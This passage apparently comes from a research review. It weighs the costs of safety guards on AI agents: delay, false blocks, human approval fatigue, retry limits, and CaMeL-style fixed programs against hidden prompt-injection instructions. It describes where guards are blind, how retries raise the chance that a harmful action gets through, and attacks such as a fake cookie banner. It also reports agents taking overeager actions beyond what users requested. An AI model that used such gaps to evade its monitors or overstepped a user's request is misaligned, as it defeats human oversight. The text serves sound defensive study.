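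According to Toyoda and colleagues, five of the 15 routes avoid every guard position except the one in the kernel, the core of the operating system. A guard there can monitor almost everything the agent's programs do, except work that stays in the memory of the agent's own software. But kernel records do not include the content of a request, and they mix the agent's activity with that of unrelated programs. A kernel guard can detect that a program is deleting thesis.tex, but not whether the user asked for the deletion.

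These results come mainly from analysing the designs. Toyoda and colleagues also ran the eight designs with two real agent programs and compared each guard's log with the kernel's record. The outcomes matched the analysis, but the test actions covered only four of the 15 routes.

The 7.24% that Zheng and colleagues report for StepGuard covers inspection of every tool call in AgentDojo. On a real computer, however, one tool call may start a script that takes hundreds of further actions, and the guard checks only the command that started the script, which takes 0.6 seconds.

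### Hiding the delay

The published timings all count the check as time the agent spends waiting. Some of that waiting is avoidable, but these studies only allow an estimate of how much.

The simplest way to reduce the delay is to act on the guard's decision before it has finished writing. Safety Sentry reasons briefly, gives its decision as a single token, and then writes an explanation. If the decision is to run the action, the system can start it immediately while the guard finishes the explanation. Chen and colleagues point out that the decision is available early, but they do not measure how much time acting on it then would save.

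A larger saving is possible if the agent keeps working during the check. It can continue through actions that the system is able to reverse, and wait only before those it can't. Suppose a task has $n$ steps of $a$ seconds each, a check takes $c$ seconds, and $k$ of the steps are irreversible, including the final reply. If every action waits for its check, the task takes

$$n(a + c)$$

seconds. If only the irreversible ones wait, and the guard can run several checks at the same time, it takes at most

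$$na + kc$$

With Safety Sentry's timings and 50 steps, the first formula gives 266 seconds. If five of the steps are irreversible, the second formula gives about 195 seconds. The latency ratio falls from 1.42 to 1.04, but the developer still pays for all 50 checks.

When the guard rejects an action that has already run, the system has to reverse it and discard whatever the agent did next. With Safety Sentry, the discarded work would usually be less than one step, because a check takes less time than a step. TRIAD's guard is slower than its agent, so the agent could take two or three more steps based on a plan that the guard would change before the guard responds.

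Someone also has to decide which actions are reversible, which is not always obvious. Reading a confidential file changes nothing on the disk, so a system might allow it before the check finishes. But the agent could then send the contents in a message, which can't be undone. The system would have to treat every outgoing message as irreversible and hold it until all earlier checks finish.

Checking afterwards takes the same idea further. The system saves the old state, runs the action, and restores the saved state if the guard later objects. Claude Code relies on something similar for edits to project files. If saving the state takes $s$ seconds, the guard rejects a share $p$ of actions, and each reversal takes $u$ seconds, this is faster than waiting for the check when

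$$s + pu < c$$

Suppose saving takes 0.2 seconds and a reversal takes 30 seconds. If the guard rejects 1% of actions, the average delay is 0.5 seconds per action, about a third of Safety Sentry's 1.57 seconds. The first stage of Claude Code's classifier flags 8.5% of harmless actions. If the guard rejected actions at that rate, the average delay would rise to 2.75 seconds, and waiting would be quicker. This method therefore works poorly with a guard that often raises false alarms, even if its checks are fast.

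A robot cannot undo a fire by reversing its actions, and keeping actions reversible can also conflict with the task. If an agent deletes thesis.tex to free disk space, it cannot keep a backup on the same disk, because the backup would take up the space the deletion was meant to free.

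## What checking costs in completed work

A guard can also make an agent fail tasks it would otherwise complete. If a person needs 30 minutes to finish each task the agent abandons, every extra percentage point of failed tasks adds an average of 18 seconds of human work per task. By this measure, the 79 seconds that Safety Sentry would add to a 50-action task are equivalent to 4.4 percentage points of extra failures. This comparison favors fast guards that cause failures, because it counts the agent's waiting time the same as a person's working time.

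With the guard tested in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), lost work clearly matters more than delay. The guard records which files the agent made from which others, so it can stop the agent from emailing a harmless-looking report built from data that the user wanted kept private. A check took a median of 24 milliseconds, or about 1.2 seconds over 50 actions. With two small agents, the guard cut the number of attacked runs that ended in a forbidden action from 110 to 13 of 240. But completed harmless runs fell from 214 to 206 of 240, a loss of 3.3 percentage points, equivalent to a minute's delay per task. When the guard's records were incomplete and it blocked whatever it couldn't judge, completion of harmless runs fell to 76.7%.

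Slow guards can prevent even more work from being completed. RoboSafe blocked most harmless household tasks and reduced completion by 53 points, equivalent to 16 minutes per task.

### How errors accumulate

The longer a task runs, the more likely it is that at least one harmless action will be blocked. If errors are independent and the false positive rate is $p$, the chance that none of $n$ harmless actions is blocked is $(1 - p)^n$. The table shows this chance for Anthropic's classifier, which has a false positive rate of 0.4% with both stages and 8.5% with the first stage alone.

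| Harmless actions reviewed | No wrongful block at 0.4% | No wrongful block at 8.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 96% | 41% |
| 50 | 82% | 1.2% |
| 100 | 67% | 0.01% |
| 500 | 13% | practically 0% |

Misses accumulate in the same way, but only over harmful actions. At the 17% miss rate Anthropic found for overeager actions, the classifier would stop one harmful action 83% of the time, every one of four 47% of the time, and every one of ten 16% of the time.

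Because harmful actions are rare, most blocks may be mistakes even with a false positive rate of 0.4%. Suppose one in 1,000 reviewed actions is harmful. Out of 100,000 actions, the classifier would block 83 of the 100 harmful ones and about 400 harmless ones, so about five out of six blocks would be mistakes.

Wrongful blocks are probably not independent of one another. A project with an unusual set-up may trigger the same wrongful block repeatedly, while other projects never trigger one. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that the software company Gusto found at least one block in roughly 10% of its Claude Code sessions. If each reviewed action had an independent 0.4% chance of being wrongly blocked, wrongful blocks alone would produce that share in sessions of 26 reviewed actions. If Gusto's sessions are typically longer, either its false positive rate is below 0.4%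 or the blocks cluster in a few sessions.

### What happens after a block

A wrongful block is most damaging when it ends the task. At a false positive rate of 0.4%, a third of harmless tasks with 100 reviewed actions would fail, a loss equivalent to ten minutes per task. If the guard refers the action to a person instead, the agent has to wait for an answer but can still finish the task.

When Claude Code and Codex block an action, they tell the agent why so that it can try something else. Claude Code also tells the agent to look for a safer path and not to work around the block. Anthropic says that a wrongful block therefore leads to a single retry, after which the agent usually finds an alternative. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex found an acceptable solution after more than half of all denials. If an agent recovered from half of its wrongful blocks, 18% of the 100-action tasks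 would fail instead of 33%. However, the Codex figure also includes justified denials, and recovery from a wrongful block may be harder if the blocked action was the only way to do the job.

Retries also give a harmful action more chances to get through. If a guard independently misses 17% of attempts, an agent that tries three times has a 43% chance of succeeding at least once. Both companies therefore limit retries. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval, or ends the process if no user is present. Codex stops after "repeated denials", but Trębacz and colleagues don't say how many.

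An agent would take an average of 5,000 harmless actions to reach 20 wrongful blocks at a false positive rate of 0.4%, but only about 235 at a rate of 8.5%. This matters most for unattended work. Vorwerck describes an agent at the self-driving company Nuro that ran from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and produced three sets of code changes. A limit reached after a few hundred actions could have ended that run early.

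In *OSGuard*, Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan (2026) measured how a guard with retries affected whole tasks. They gave an agent 45 ordinary computer tasks in which an easy shortcut would cause damage. In one, the user asks the agent to clear the YouTube history, which it has to do without deleting the rest of the browsing history. After each run, a program checked whether the agent had finished the task and whether it had damaged anything else.

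The agent used Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the guard used Gemini 3 Pro Preview. After a block, the agent could revise its action twice before the run ended.

| Outcome | Without the guard | With the guard |
|---|---|---|
| Completed safely | 28 | 28 |
| Completed with damage | 17 | 15 |
| Ended by the retry limit | – | 2 |

The guard turned one damaging run into a safe one and stopped another, but it also stopped a run that had previously succeeded. Three changed outcomes are too few to estimate how often a guard stops runs that would have succeeded. The larger problem in this test was that the guard prevented so little damage. In a separate test on single actions, it classified 79.9% correctly but did much worse on actions from tasks like these.

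### Asking people instead

Human approval is the usual alternative to an automated reviewer. Anthropic compared the two using 1,053 professional testers hired through a research company. The testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm because only the text of the prompt had changed.

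The testers refused the command in 143 cases (13.6%), while the classifier blocked it in 89%. The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and testers refused only six that the classifier allowed. Requiring approval from both would therefore have raised the share blocked only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The gap is large, but Anthropic ran the comparison on its own product. The testers weren't working on their own code and had little to lose. Each saw only one dangerous command, and it was obvious, whereas the real overeager actions that the classifier missed mostly involved unclear permission. Anthropic also reports no false positive rate for this test, in which a guard that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

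People did much better in two independent studies. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond the user's request, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of them harmful. Some saw an ordinary approval prompt. Others also saw the user's instructions and either a full log of earlier steps or a summary of what the steps would cause together.

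| Study and type of approval | Harmful actions refused | Harmless actions refused | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yan, every action | 59.6% | 5.9% | 8 s |
| Yan, only actions a model had flagged | 53.9% | 3.1% | 12 s |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16 s |
| Hossain and colleagues, full log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 39 s |
| Hossain and colleagues, combined consequences | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33 s |

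Yan reports average times, while Hossain and colleagues report medians. The difference between the log and the summary of consequences could be due to chance.

Harmful requests were common in both studies, and the sessions were short. Anthropic's test was closer to normal work, with a single dangerous command among many routine ones. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. The 13.6% therefore seems a fair estimate of the share of dangerous commands that tired people catch when prompts are uninformative, but not of the share people are able to catch.

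People in these studies also refused a far larger share of harmless actions than the 0.4% that Anthropic's classifier blocked, and better information made them refuse more. At 8 to 33 seconds per decision, approving 50 actions would take 7 to 28 minutes, for a task that takes the agent ten minutes.

Writing rules in advance did not save Yan's participants much of this work. One group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the task. They blocked 40% of the actions that went beyond the request, a smaller share than either of the other groups.

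In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents. Anthropic takes this as a sign that users examine plans more closely. That is plausible, but the two rates aren't directly comparable. Most single commands are harmless, so even a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them, and a user may reject a safe plan because they want the work done differently. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes agents that ask for approval of the plan instead of every step. This reduces interruptions, but any check of a whole plan misses problems that arise only after approval.

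A guard that interrupts too often can end up giving no protection, because tired users often switch it off. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks bypassed. In a small survey for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 people said they used "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and in 80 of them the user had approved actions automatically.

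Asking for approval less often may avoid this. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) describes a system that asks only at selected steps. The system completed all 97 harmless tasks in a benchmark with an average of 0.75 prompts per task, but simulated people answered the prompts.

Anthropic also reports that business customers who use auto mode submit about 25% more pull requests, and Vorwerck reports that Claude Code works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. The 25% figure is weak evidence that fewer interruptions increase output, because customers chose whether to use auto mode and those who did may already have been more productive. More pull requests also don't necessarily mean more useful work.

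### Fixing the program in advance

Developers can also restrict the agent so that checking becomes easy. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, does this to protect agents from instructions that attackers hide in emails or web pages. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain how it works:

1. A "privileged" language model reads only the user's request and writes a program containing every tool call the agent may make.
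2. An interpreter runs the program. When the program needs information from untrusted text, a second, "quarantined" model extracts it. This model has no tools and cannot send instructions to the first.
3. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, it checks these labels against fixed rules.

Suppose a user asks an agent to delete the files that an email from a colleague lists as obsolete. The program reads the email, has the quarantined model extract the file names, and deletes those files. If an attacker has added an instruction to forward the thesis, the instruction has no effect, because the program contains no step that sends anything. But the attacker could still add thesis.tex to the list. A rule against deleting files named in untrusted text would prevent this, but it would also block the deletions the user asked for.

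CaMeL does not check whether the program itself is harmful. If the privileged model writes a program that deletes thesis.tex without a backup, the interpreter's label checks will not block it.

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested the restriction on 112 industrial maintenance tasks, using teams of agents built on five models. Using CaMeL for each agent reduced the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the average reduction was 13.4 percentage points, equivalent to four minutes per task.

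These losses came from the fixed program, since no rules about data were used. Most failures occurred when the need for an extra step became apparent only during the task. For example, if the tape is full, an ordinary agent can look for another place to put the backup, but an agent using CaMeL can do so only if the program already includes that option.

The benefit also depends on the model. In a separate test with hidden instructions, CaMeL reduced the average share of successful attacks from 12.9% to 0.2%. Even without CaMeL, however, only 1.5% of the attacks succeeded against Fable 5, and none of the 949 succeeded against GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger attacks might still succeed against GPT-5.5. Because such models already resisted nearly all the attacks in this test, the reason to use CaMeL with them is its guarantee that untrusted text cannot add new actions.

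The remaining successful attacks occurred when one agent put untrusted text into its instructions to another. A version called multi-CaMeL, which keeps instructions and data separate between agents, stopped every attack in the test. It reduced the share of maintenance tasks completed by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point with the two strongest models.

Rules about data further reduce the number of tasks completed. Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL with its rules on 97 harmless tasks from AgentDojo, using Claude Haiku 4.5. CaMeL completed 49 tasks and blocked 26. In the other 22, the program ran but did not do what the user wanted. A stronger model would probably do better on those 22.

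CaMeL also uses more tokens. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) measured 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens on the median AgentDojo task with GPT-4o. *Think Twice Before You Act* (2026) reports running times for other defences on the same benchmark. Its own method, which also isolates planning, took about 3.7 times as long as an undefended agent. Progent, which applies rules to tool calls, took 1.2 times as long, and DRIFT took 7.3 times as long.

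One advantage of a fixed program is that a guard can check the complete plan before anything happens. CaMeLoT turns the program into a finite-state machine and tests all its paths against rules in temporal logic, such as "never delete a file before copying it". If a path breaks a rule, CaMeLoT shows that path to the privileged model, which rewrites the program. A wrongful block then often adds one more round of planning and leaves no half-finished work.

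Writing the whole program in advance is much harder for an agent that operates a desktop through screenshots, because the program has to handle cookie banners, unexpected windows and buttons that don't respond. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) reports that such programs averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five calls and four branches on AgentDojo. Roughly half of each program never ran.

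This version of CaMeL was tested on 109 tasks that an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without it. With one program per task, the restricted agent completed 31 (28%). With five programs per task, at least one succeeded on 62 (57%). The higher figure applies only if someone can tell which of the five will work.

The restricted agent used 1.88 times as many tokens as an ordinary one. A variant that called the planner at every step, while still hiding untrusted text from it, used 29.6 times as many. Attackers could mislead the fixed program without adding any steps. In one attack, an advertisement imitated a cookie banner, and the program's step for closing such banners took the agent to the attacker's website.

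Other designs from 2026 are meant to let agents complete more tasks despite the checks. *SecureClaw* (2026) lets the agent choose each tool call after seeing earlier results. It completed 59 of 97 harmless AgentDojo tasks, while CaMeL, which the researchers had to adapt for the test, completed 29. However, SecureClaw let a few attacks through, while CaMeL let none through.

*CapLite* (2026) instead reduces the computation needed. With small language models, it used 17,100 tokens per task, compared with 93,700 for CaMeL and 28,000 for an undefended agent. It stopped every attack and completed about as many tasks as CaMeL. But under attack, it completed only 29.0% of the user's tasks, compared with 40.6% for Progent, which let 676 attacks succeed.

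*ATrust* (2026) describes a defence that starts with a narrow set of trusted information and adds what the task requires as the agent works. Across ten combinations of benchmark and model, between 0.18% and 4.48% of attacks succeeded. In eight of the ten, the agent completed more of the user's tasks under attack with the defence than without it. An undefended agent may abandon the user's task to follow an attacker's instructions, so a guard can increase the number of tasks completed as well as reduce it.
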